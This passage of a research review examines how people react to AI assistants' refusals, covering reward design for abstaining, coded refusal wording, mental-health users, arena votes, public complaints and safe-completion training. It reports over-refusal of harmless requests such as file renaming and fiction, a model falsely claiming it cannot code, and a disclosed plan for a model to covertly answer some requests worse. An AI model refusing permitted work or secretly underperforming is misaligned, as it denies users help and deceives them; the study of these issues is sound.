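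An answer with a warning might satisfy people more than a refusal because it still gives them an answer they can check. Nahar and colleagues found that people tended to be more satisfied with replies that sounded more confident, so a warning probably lowers satisfaction somewhat too, though the study did not test hedged answers.

### Whether the results apply to moral and policy refusals

Both reasons in Nahar and colleagues' experiment concerned a lack of reliable information. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on when language models should decline to answer, distinguishes refusing for lack of knowledge from responding cautiously to a perceived risk. People have reason to react differently to the two.

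Refusing on moral grounds may threaten the face of the person asking, meaning how they want others to see them. For example, "I can't help because this could be used to stalk someone" may imply that they have bad intentions, while "I couldn't find enough information" implies only that the assistant was unable to answer. People also know that an assistant refusing on moral grounds could probably have answered, so they may feel that it is withholding something.

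Some of the benefit of giving a reason seems to carry over, since Zheng and colleagues' questions included dangerous and offensive topics. Webb and colleagues' robot also gave a kind of moral reason, since it prioritised a person in danger over its teammate. But the robot was not criticising the player, who would probably have made the same choice.

It is less clear how the effect of frequency would carry over to moral refusals. The researchers scattered refusals at random among ordinary questions, whereas moral refusals probably cluster around certain people. A nurse who asks about overdoses all day may receive many, while someone who asks for recipes receives none. Being suspected repeatedly could annoy the nurse more than being told repeatedly that the assistant doesn't know. But if the assistant always refuses the same kind of request, its refusals are easier to predict, and people might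 get used to them. An experiment could test this by giving people two or four refusals for each kind of reason, on topics they need for a task.

### What training on satisfaction would reward

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings or preferences, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach them to guess. In their experiment, participants' satisfaction ratings averaged about 3 points for false answers and 1.91 for the best-rated refusals. An assistant trained only to maximise those ratings would score higher by guessing than by refusing, even if its guess were certain to be wrong.

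A reward that counts errors can change this. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model on school mathematics problems. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the average reward for answering is:

p − λ(1 − p)

The model should therefore answer only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75 per cent.

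The size of the penalty was hard to set. The untrained model was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above about 75 per cent accuracy, the model soon passed that level and continued to answer 94 per cent of the problems. With a much larger penalty, which raised the threshold to 90 per cent, its accuracy reached only 77 to 80 per cent and it stopped answering. It then made no mistakes, but this was the most extreme form of over-refusal, because it also refused the many problems it could have solved.

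Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers seems to be less effective. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain, but the models rarely did.

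These rewards depend on knowing which answers are correct, which is easy in school mathematics and harder in ordinary conversation. Where developers have to rely on people's ratings, they could have raters check the facts before scoring a reply. Nahar and colleagues told participants which answers were false only after they had finished rating. Asking them to rate the replies again would show whether they still preferred a false answer to a refusal once they knew it was false.

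## How current assistants phrase refusals, including to people in distress

When recent AI assistants refuse a harmful request, they usually say the request is wrong and seldom apologise. Most of the experiments described so far used replies prepared by researchers, so they show how people react to certain wordings but not how often assistants use them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the wording of 16 language models' replies to 200 harmful requests.

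About a third of the requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest from a safety test. They covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and self-harm. Li and colleagues tested 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Qwen families, counting four of them twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to how most of those four refused.

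The models refused 77 per cent of the requests and complied fully or partly with 21 per cent. The provider's safety filter blocked the other 2 per cent, so a user would have received no reply. This happened most with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, whose filters each blocked 19 of the 200 requests.

### One refusal, coded line by line

Li and colleagues coded each reply for what it did, what reason it gave and how it was worded. One of their worked examples is an older Claude model's reply to someone who wanted code for a fake login page that would capture people's passwords. The reply did not supply the code, so they classed it as noncompliance. They then coded the reason and the wording:

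| Words in the reply | Code |
|---|---|
| "I apologize" | Apology |
| "I cannot provide code" | Explicit refusal |
| "That would be unethical and likely illegal" | Ethical reason, and a negative judgement of the request |
| "Instead, I would suggest" | Suggestion of a better course of action |

Each refusal is classified under only one reason. If a reply mentions several, the one closest to the words of refusal counts. For example, a reply that cites the developer's guidelines right after "I can't" and ethics two sentences later counts as a policy refusal.

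Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed on every action and reason. GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 replies. It matched the human coding of reasons 94 per cent of the time, but it was less reliable at judging whether a reply suggested a better course of action. A second AI coder found only six of the 20 suggestions the humans had marked, so the figures for suggestions are best ignored.

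### Whose fault the reason implies

The models' refusals gave these reasons. The wordings are invented replies to the request for a fake login page.

| Reason | Share of refusals | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "I can't write that, because it would be stealing people's passwords." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to write fake login pages." |
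| Inability | 1% | "I'm not able to write code." |

GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all older models, produced more than two thirds of the refusals that gave no reason. GPT-4o nearly always used the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" or a close variant. Among the other 13 entries in the study, 84 per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason and only 9 per cent gave none. So developers have largely moved away from the flat refusals that people disliked most in the rating experiments.

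Assistants rarely give inability as the reason for a refusal, and when they do, it is not always true. In another of Li and colleagues' worked examples, an older model told a user that it could not write malware because it was not capable of writing code, and then outlined how a criminal might go about it.

The reason an assistant gives also indicates who is responsible for the refusal. Suppose the person who wants the fake login page runs a company's security training and plans to test whether staff would fall for it. If the assistant cites its guidelines, the trainer may think the rule is too broad, but the rule is the developer's, and the assistant has said nothing about the trainer. If the assistant says that the page would be a way of stealing passwords, it attributes the refusal to the trainer's request and presents the judgement as its own rather than a company's. In politeness theory,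 this is a greater threat to the trainer's positive face.

Citing policy still has disadvantages. If the assistant says "It would be stealing people's passwords," the trainer can answer the objection, for example by explaining that the company has approved the test. "My guidelines don't allow it" leaves nothing to discuss. It could also suggest that the assistant would happily help a thief if its developer had not forbidden it, much as a robot that says it is unable to obey can seem to have no moral objection.

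An assistant can also give an ethical reason without condemning the person. Li and colleagues coded a negative judgement only when the reply called the request or its purpose wrong, for example inappropriate or illegal, and not when it merely named the harmful content. GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87 per cent of its refusals but judged the request negatively in 61 per cent, so at least a quarter gave an ethical reason without a negative judgement.

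### The decline of the apology

Ninety per cent of the refusals were explicit, and GPT-5.5 found no hedges such as "I don't think I can". Only 3 per cent explained the problem before saying no, which is one way people soften a refusal. The models offered to help with something else in 55 per cent of refusals and supplied other information or advice in 39 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals. By early 2026, this had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. The table includes some of the models in between, and two from other companies for comparison.

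| Model | Apologised | Judged the request negatively | Offered other help | Supplied other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 78% | 56% | 33% |

The decline in apologies occurred in models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which also date from 2024, never apologised, while the larger Qwen model still did so in about 60 per cent of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the study, and these may refuse differently.

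GPT-4o's refusals contained only an apology, whereas GPT-5.3's usually explained what was wrong with the request and offered an alternative. Refusals from Anthropic's models already included a judgement of the request in 2024, and later ones kept the judgement but dropped the apology. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the developers wanted more decisive refusals or whether the change was a side effect of training for something else.

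A linguistic analysis, *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025), found a similar mixture of apology and judgement in chatbots' refusals. It examines how the wording of refusals expresses values and positions the user in relation to those values. The refusals began with an apology but then went further, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Zappavigna calls this moral regulation, because the chatbot is telling people how to behave as well as declining to help. The description fits the early Claude models better than GPT-4o, which apologised but hardly ever moralised.

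It is debatable whether anything is lost when assistants drop apologies. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that people apologize to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and that chatbots are probably not the kind of agent that can do any of this. On that view, an assistant is more honest without the apology. But the "sorry" in "Sorry, I can't help with that" is mostly a courtesy, and few users would take it as remorse. The reply to Riley that people rated most appropriate also included an apology.

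Neither Li and colleagues nor Zappavigna measured how users reacted to refusals; both studied only the wording. It is therefore unclear which model's refusals people would prefer. The earlier experiments support either answer, because GPT-5.3 gives more reasons and alternatives than GPT-4o but also more reproach. People's preference may depend on how serious the request was and how they felt when making it.

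### What people seeking support said about refusals

Researchers have studied reactions more closely among the many people who turn to assistants for mental-health support. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, openly or by implication. With 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, that is about a million people a week.

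Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people in the United States who used language models for support and 21 mental-health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The researchers' definition of a refusal included replies that steered the conversation to another topic.

In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, but with so few people and such varied answers, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the long-term effects more favourably (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). The averages were close to the midpoint, so participants did not regard refusals as plainly harmful, even though the researchers had taken the cases from news reports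 and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves. Their reactions, as described in the interviews, depended partly on what they had expected. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to AI characters, and his friends had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, and when it refused to discuss something, he reacted with "how dare you? You're my friend". Another user, who was refused help during an online quarrel, felt "kind of betrayed", despite knowing that the refusal came from a machine's safety rules.

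The professionals worried that nobody has defined the relationship between an assistant and its user. One therapist tells every patient at the start that she must act if she believes they are going to kill themselves. Both groups wanted assistants to explain their limits early on in a similar way. One professional compared this explanation to the label on a medicine and suggested that it list signs that the tool was starting to do harm.

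In many of the cases users described, the assistant had misunderstood them. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The assistant replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt unsupported and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. The assistant told a woman who was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual, "I can't break curses for you." She had not asked it to and found the reply insulting.

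These were over-refusals, and both users said that a question would have been better. A professional said the same about a harder case, someone asking where to buy methamphetamine. She understood why an assistant would decline, but said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. Asking "What's going on that makes you want it?" does not suggest that the assistant is ready to carry out the request, unlike the robot's question about which computer to knock over.

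Users distinguished between hard refusals, such as "I can't talk about that", and soft ones, which change the subject. Hard refusals felt shaming. One woman, who manages a disability by talking to chatbots and saving her energy for the people in her life, said the first hard refusal "feels awful", but she had come to prefer hard refusals because "they're easy to identify". She described soft refusals as camouflage because stock phrases appeared while the conversation seemed to be continuing, which made it hard to know what she had triggered.

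Her view complicates the case for vague partial answers, which Zheng and colleagues tested only in single exchanges. A person who talks to the same assistant every day has time to learn to recognize evasion, and may then trust the rest of the conversation less.

Users instead wanted refusals that did not blame them. The woman who preferred hard refusals liked a message from the companion app Replika, which said it was still learning to talk about the topic. That avoids blaming the user but may not be true. Another suggestion was "I'm an AI, not human, so I can make mistakes", followed by a wish not to hurt the user with them. This is just as gentle, and it is accurate. Blaming the developer might work less well, because the woman who had asked about the prayer already heard hard refusals as a "corporate" voice, clearly different from the one she had been talking to.

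### Referrals and what happens afterwards

Many refusals end by telling the person to seek professional help, and people's reactions depended heavily on whether they could get it. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. He was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been right. The woman with a disability was afraid to call 988, the American crisis line, because a call can lead to police coming to the caller's home. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed.

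One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI during a mental-health crisis, grew frustrated because the assistant mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. Sixteen per cent of respondents said they simply went to sleep after using AI. The paper treats this as a less desirable outcome than taking a step towards help, but still as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That reading is reasonable, but it does not show that the assistant's reply was the cause, and the study could only include people who survived the crisis.

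The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly supported referrals, but said that being given only a phone number can feel like being hung up on. One proposed asking the person which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use. Choosing is a small step towards calling, and it reminds the person that they still have some control.

Some users came to accept the refusal, and others went elsewhere. The woman who had asked about the prayer switched to Gemini. The user who had felt betrayed came to see the assistant as "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help. A therapist said her clients are often upset when she has to report that they are at risk. She can try to rebuild their trust in later sessions, but she doubted that an assistant could.

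The interviews covered only six users, all volunteers, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of these reactions is. They are most useful for learning about things that a rating taken after a single reply would miss, such as a user's earlier friendship with the chatbot or later search for another one.

### Rejection, shame and requests about self-harm

Ni and Yang give the name "abrupt refusal secondary harm" to the distress people may feel when a warm conversation suddenly ends in a safety message. They describe a user of the Chinese social network RedNote who felt unconditional empathy from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted. They explain this distress using attachment theory, which concerns the bonds people form with those they rely on for comfort. In therapy, ending treatment suddenly and without preparation counts as abandonment. Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot's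 sudden withdrawal could similarly leave people feeling rejected or ashamed, and make them less willing to seek help again.

Their paper is conceptual, with no user study, and they present the idea as a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues' interviews offer some support, since users spoke of shame and of losing a friend. One of the professionals predicted that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

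Li and colleagues found that models were gentler when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm than about any other kind of harm, with the most empathy and apology and the least judgement. Even so, about 40 per cent of these refusals judged the request negatively. This is troubling because people who think about harming themselves often feel deep shame already, and British clinical guidance asks staff not to be judgemental towards them.

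The figure needs some care. It comes from little more than 200 refusals of 15 requests. Those that Li and colleagues print ask for a method, which is very different from a remark about ageing or grief. The coding was also fairly broad, as three of their worked examples show:

- One reply said that it was "not safe or ethical" to encourage or assist self-harm. The coders marked this as a negative judgement, although what the sentence literally condemns is the act of helping.
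- Another said, "I cannot provide instructions on how to harm yourself," and urged the person to contact someone they trusted or a professional. The coders found no negative judgement in it.
- A third began, "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling," and went straight to sources of help without ever saying no.

A person in despair may think the first reply criticises them, when it criticises the assistant's help. The second is just as firm but avoids this risk by leaving out the word "ethical". The third is the kindest, but the person may not realise that the assistant has refused and may ask again.

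Refusals meant to be empathetic can also sound judgmental. When someone asked how to paralyse a person with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encouraged them to see a mental-health professional if they were thinking about hurting others. Li and colleagues consider this disguised condemnation because it treats the request as a symptom. It may sound that way to a novelist, but it could be the most useful sentence in the reply for someone with violent urges.

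Ni and Yang propose replacing the sudden cut-off with a series of steps. The assistant would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the person's distress, say that its safety rules may restrict the topic, offer several safe options and help the person choose one. Their sample wording includes "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." This is close to what Li and colleagues classify as a policy reason, which assistants gave in only 6 per cent of refusals. It may suit someone prone to shame, because it attributes the refusal to the assistant's design rather than to them. Other sample lines are less convincing. One refers to what is "safe for both of us", which implies that the assistant is also in danger.

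### The case for a firm refusal

An assistant should not provide a lethal method, even if refusing makes the person feel rejected, because they can recover from the rejection but not from using the method. Ni and Yang agree that refusal is necessary, but they warn that their gentler steps might prolong a high-risk conversation, and they want randomised trials to check. Continuing the conversation can also do harm, and developers face lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly failed to discourage suicide.

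The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study also argued that a language model's replies are too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis. One accepted that a person might feel the AI was giving up on them, but thought any other reply could also be misread, and saw no safer default than sending people to human help. Users gave this approach some support too. One came to think the assistant had been right to send him for help, and another preferred refusals she could recognise.

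However, an assistant can refuse to give a method and still talk with the person. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which tested eight models on messages about suicide and self-harm, concludes that requests for instructions may warrant firm boundaries, but that the assistant can still discuss the person's distress. It also cautions that a reply is not necessarily safe just because it continues the conversation. The same message can contain a request that the assistant must decline and a disclosure that it should respond to, just as the question about deleted phone messages had a part that was safe to answer.

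For example, an assistant could say, "I won't give you ways to hurt yourself. It sounds as if tonight is very hard. Are you in danger right now?" This reply refuses explicitly without judging the person. Its question resembles what one professional in Tang and colleagues' study described as normal practice, which is to ask whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and any intention of doing so, and to respond more urgently when the answers suggest greater danger. Clinicians would need to check the wording and decide which answers should lead the assistant to urge immediate emergency help.

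The assistant could then offer a choice of crisis services. If the person won't call because they are afraid the police will come, repeating the number is unlikely to help. The assistant could instead ask who could stay with them tonight, and help them write a message to that person.

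## Reading user votes and public complaints about refusals

Interviews with a few users can explain why a refusal hurt someone, but not how most people react. Chatbot users have cast tens of thousands of votes between competing answers, and many have complained publicly about refusals. Refusals do very badly in the votes, especially when the assistant declines on ethical grounds. Developers have changed their training and policies to produce fewer flat refusals, while campaigners and prosecutors accuse the same assistants of refusing too little.

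### Votes between two anonymous answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, a person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Unlike participants in most of the experiments, these users write their own requests. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, excluding conversations with more than one request.

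Pasch found the refusals by picking out answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", labelling 3,500 answers from those comparisons by hand, and training a program to label the rest the same way. The program matched the hand labels on 88 per cent of answers it had not seen. The labels distinguish ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to current prices. They also distinguish refusals from disclaimers, in which the model mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

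| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

When one model answered normally and the other refused on ethical grounds, the refusal won only one vote in 25. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by about 21, after controlling for which models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the request.

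Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can seem like a judgement of the user, which fits politeness theory, but the votes cannot confirm this. One of Pasch's examples of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to someone who asks how to hack a computer. This reply doesn't mention ethics, so the category mixes moral explanations with flat refusals, which people dislike anyway.

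Ethical refusals may also lose more often than admissions of inability partly because they tend to face better competing answers. If one model declines to write a rude joke, the other can still write it. But a model that says it cannot look up today's gold price is probably competing with another that cannot either, and that may offer an obvious guess.

The result for ethical disclaimers is more encouraging, as they won 27 per cent of their contests with ordinary answers. People seem to mind an assistant voicing a concern much less than getting no answer. Unlike the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, a disclaimer states the concern openly. However, some disclaimers accompany a complete answer, so this is only indirect support for openly withholding part of one.

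### When the penalty shrinks

Pasch ran the requests that had received ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It left 70 per cent of them unflagged, and many of these concerned minor matters, such as lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7 per cent of the votes on unflagged requests and 11 per cent on flagged ones. On requests flagged as illicit, they won 15 per cent, lost 34 per cent and tied 51 per cent.

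Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. But both models are likely to refuse a request that plainly breaks the rules, which gives the voter little reason to prefer either response. Refusals would then tie instead of losing, even if no voter approved of them, and the large share of ties on illicit requests suggests that this happened often. The comparison of flagged and unflagged requests cannot separate the two explanations because it does not account for the other model's behaviour.

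Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with an increase of one standard deviation in length associated with a 9-point rise in the chance of winning. Closer similarity to the wording of the request was associated with a 1.6-point rise. Pasch therefore advises developers to avoid stock phrases and to give context, reasons or alternatives. The controlled experiments support that advice, but the votes add less support than they appear to, because voters may just like long answers. Across all answers, including ordinary ones, the same increase in length was associated with a rise of about 8 points.

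These people also chose to visit a site for comparing models, and some of them were probably testing what a model would refuse. They voted before 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. Like the controlled ratings, their votes do not measure harm to anyone else.

### How AI judges vote

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers when testing and training models. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the Chatbot Arena comparisons to two AI judges. Ethical refusals won 31 per cent of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27 per cent with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8 per cent among users.

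These figures overstate the disagreement because the AI judges rarely declared a tie, which gave every kind of answer more chances to win. The next table, calculated from Pasch's published rates, shows the share of wins among comparisons that had a winner.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
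| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The gap between users and the AI judges is still large for ethical refusals but has almost disappeared for technical ones. Users preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both AI judges preferred ethical refusals. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and thinks it comes from training the judges to value caution, although the study could not examine their training.

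The word "bias" does not mean that the judges were wrong, and Pasch takes no position on who was right. A user who asks for a racist joke may well prefer the model that writes it over the one that declines, but a judge that prefers the refusal has good grounds. The practical danger is that a developer may treat an AI judge as a cheap substitute for users. An assistant trained on the judges' choices would learn to refuse more often on ethical grounds than one trained on users' votes, and neither source measures how much harm an answer would do.

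### Complaints from 2023 to 2026

A vote records which answer someone preferred but not why. Public complaints often give the reason, usually in some detail.

*‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’*, Zhong's article for the Daily Dot, describes complaints by Reddit users in 2023 that Meta's model Llama 2 lectured them about harmless requests. One person asked Llama 2 to rename files whose names ended in "mp4" without the dot. It reportedly called the request harmful and unethical, because renaming a file without the user's consent might damage their device or data. Another user said it declined to write a story with a sad ending because this might make readers feel bad.

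A third person asked Llama 2 for a song about how beautiful their girlfriend was. The model refused, and kept refusing after the user explained that women where they lived were not offended by such compliments. The user complained that the model "wants to be a teacher instead of a tool". Dwayne Charrington, a web developer, asked for a model "that doesn't assume the user is trying to commit a crime".

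Some of the complaints in the article are less persuasive. Users also objected when Llama 2 would not list the ingredients of methamphetamine, a request many people would want an assistant to decline. A complaint shows that a refusal annoyed someone, but the reader still has to judge whether it was an over-refusal.

The next large outcry was about Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken some answers. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, whose safety filters passed some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users could see when this happened. But on page 13 of the accompanying documentation, Anthropic disclosed that when requests seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, Fable 5 would answer them itself, slightly worse than it could, without telling users.

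According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics said academics could no longer measure the model properly and users would struggle to trust any of its answers. The next evening, Anthropic gave in and announced that it would switch these requests to Opus 4.8 openly as well.

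Participants in the experiment on partial answers never learned that the chatbot was being vague deliberately, but in this episode people found out, and many were furious about the concealment in particular. They were researchers and commentators with a professional interest, so ordinary users might care less. Still, designers drawn to vague answers by their good ratings should consider how users will feel if they discover the practice.

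The visible switches caused complaints too. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that standard cancer terminology set off the filters for the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. A switch is milder than a refusal because the person still gets an answer, but an immunologist may need the stronger model most on these topics.

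Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (July 2026) is a complaint about Claude's newer models by a fiction writer who had long preferred Claude. The writer had planned a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 declined, saying it was uncomfortable presenting such material as fact. It still refused after the writer explained that the story was fiction and that the texts might turn out to be forged. Later, in a new conversation, the same model wrote the scenario from the same prompts without objecting.

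The writer understandably found the inconsistency worse than the refusal. A refusal that depends on chance can't have a good reason behind it, so any reason the assistant gave looks like an excuse. The article also describes resistance to a question about Zoroaster's influence on Judaism, and says Opus 4.8 cut down an answer about imaginary alien biology to keep it "safe".

Android Authority asked its readers whether they had noticed Claude pushing back harder, and 631 voted. Even a lopsided result would not show how many Claude users had noticed a change, because readers chose whether to vote, many had presumably just read an article saying that Claude had got worse, and they had to remember how it used to behave. In the writer's own follow-up test, Claude resisted in only one of about half a dozen conversations designed to provoke it, which is less resistance than the headline suggested.

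### What complaints can and cannot show

Complaints are good evidence of which refusals make people angry. In these cases, the assistant usually reacted to a topic or a word and missed an obviously innocent purpose, and it often implied that the user had bad intentions. Users got angrier when they explained themselves and the assistant ignored the explanation. Li and colleagues found that recent models usually give a moral reason when they refuse harmful requests. If they do the same with harmless requests, ordinary users will take the refusal as an accusation.

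Complaints do not show how common such cases are. Anthropic had said that its filters would switch fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions to the other model. The many reports of switches are compatible with this figure, although IlSoftware.it suggests that they contradict it. If the true rate were 5 per cent and every session carried the same risk, 64 per cent of people would experience at least one switch in 20 sessions. With a large number of users, that would produce many angry posts. The risk also varies between users, because an immunologist will set off a biology filter far more often than someone planning a holiday.

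To measure how often an assistant refuses, researchers also need to count the requests it handles properly. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) does this for a legitimate task that involves disturbing material. Three AI judges checked whether language models had declined, for content or ethical reasons, to translate or summarise texts from criminal courts. They found refusals in 6.4 per cent of translation requests and 7.2 per cent of summary requests. At that rate, a court office that translated 50 documents a day would have about three refused, which would be a problem even if no clerk complained publicly.

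Public complaints also overrepresent certain people and cases. People share a refusal to rename a file because it is funny, but not a dull refusal to answer a tax question. Complaints from journalists and researchers are more visible because they have audiences. Users who only suspect that an answer is incomplete have nothing to post, and the critics of Fable 5 knew about the hidden limits only because Anthropic had written them down.

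Votes and complaints don't show what most people do after a refusal. They might reword the request, give up or move to another assistant, but no known study has counted how many do each. Pasch excluded longer conversations, so the study can't show any rewording. The Android Authority writer was considering a move to Google's Gemini and had come to value its consistency, but had already been tempted by its price. Developers could learn much more from their own records, for example by comparing how often people return after a refusal and after an ordinary answer.

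### Training assistants to give safe answers

OpenAI's main technical response to over-refusal is safe-completion training, which it built into GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, which led to errors in both directions. For example, the older model o3 gave full technical details in response to one question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but answered "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to another question that asked for the same information.

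The new method judges the answer instead of the request. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance where details could be dangerous, and declines politely, with a brief reason and an alternative, where no part of the answer would be safe. In a second stage, the model produces its own answers and a scoring program rewards them:

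reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that seriously breaks the safety policy gets 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, offers useful alternatives, or refuses clearly and with good reasons.

The question about recovering deleted phone messages illustrates how this works. The scores below are invented.

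| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for getting into someone else's phone | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps for restoring one's own backup, plus hints about other people's phones | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Steps for restoring one's own backup, openly declining the rest | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

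The formula gives a flat refusal almost no reward, even though it is safe, which steers the model toward better responses. Rewards given simply for refusing don't do this. The formula also rewards openness. In the example that Yuan and colleagues print, GPT-5 says at the start that it can't give detailed instructions for the fireworks question and then lists what it can do.

OpenAI changed its rules on illegal activity to match. The old rules had the model refuse anything close to a request for advice or instructions. Under the new ones, it should refuse if the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it may, for example, give a broad overview of common methods of car theft. If the person clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should politely decline to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

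Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. In the smaller models, the new training gave a similar pattern on requests with an unclear purpose. It left safety roughly unchanged on the others, apart from slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity.

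The new training also raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain follows from how the researchers defined the scale. A flat refusal automatically scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a suitable alternative scores 3, so a model that adds a useful sentence to its refusals will score higher even if users do not like it.

Human reviewers provide a better test. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 requests on illegal activity without knowing which model wrote each answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

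| Comparison | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. The result from the matched models is the most informative, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. It is good evidence that a developer can reduce flat refusals without making answers more dangerous overall.

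Still, the reviewers were reading other people's requests and did not need the answers, whereas Chatbot Arena voters had written their own requests. OpenAI was also testing its own method, and it did not report whether the people who sent the requests would have been more satisfied. Both kinds of training still produced some unsafe answers. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, the judges rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

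Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that it reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to prefer answers that were both more helpful and within its policy. After the complaints about Fable 5, the company said it was working to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. It kept the strict approach, however, because Fable 5 had the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release.

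### OpenAI's written policy

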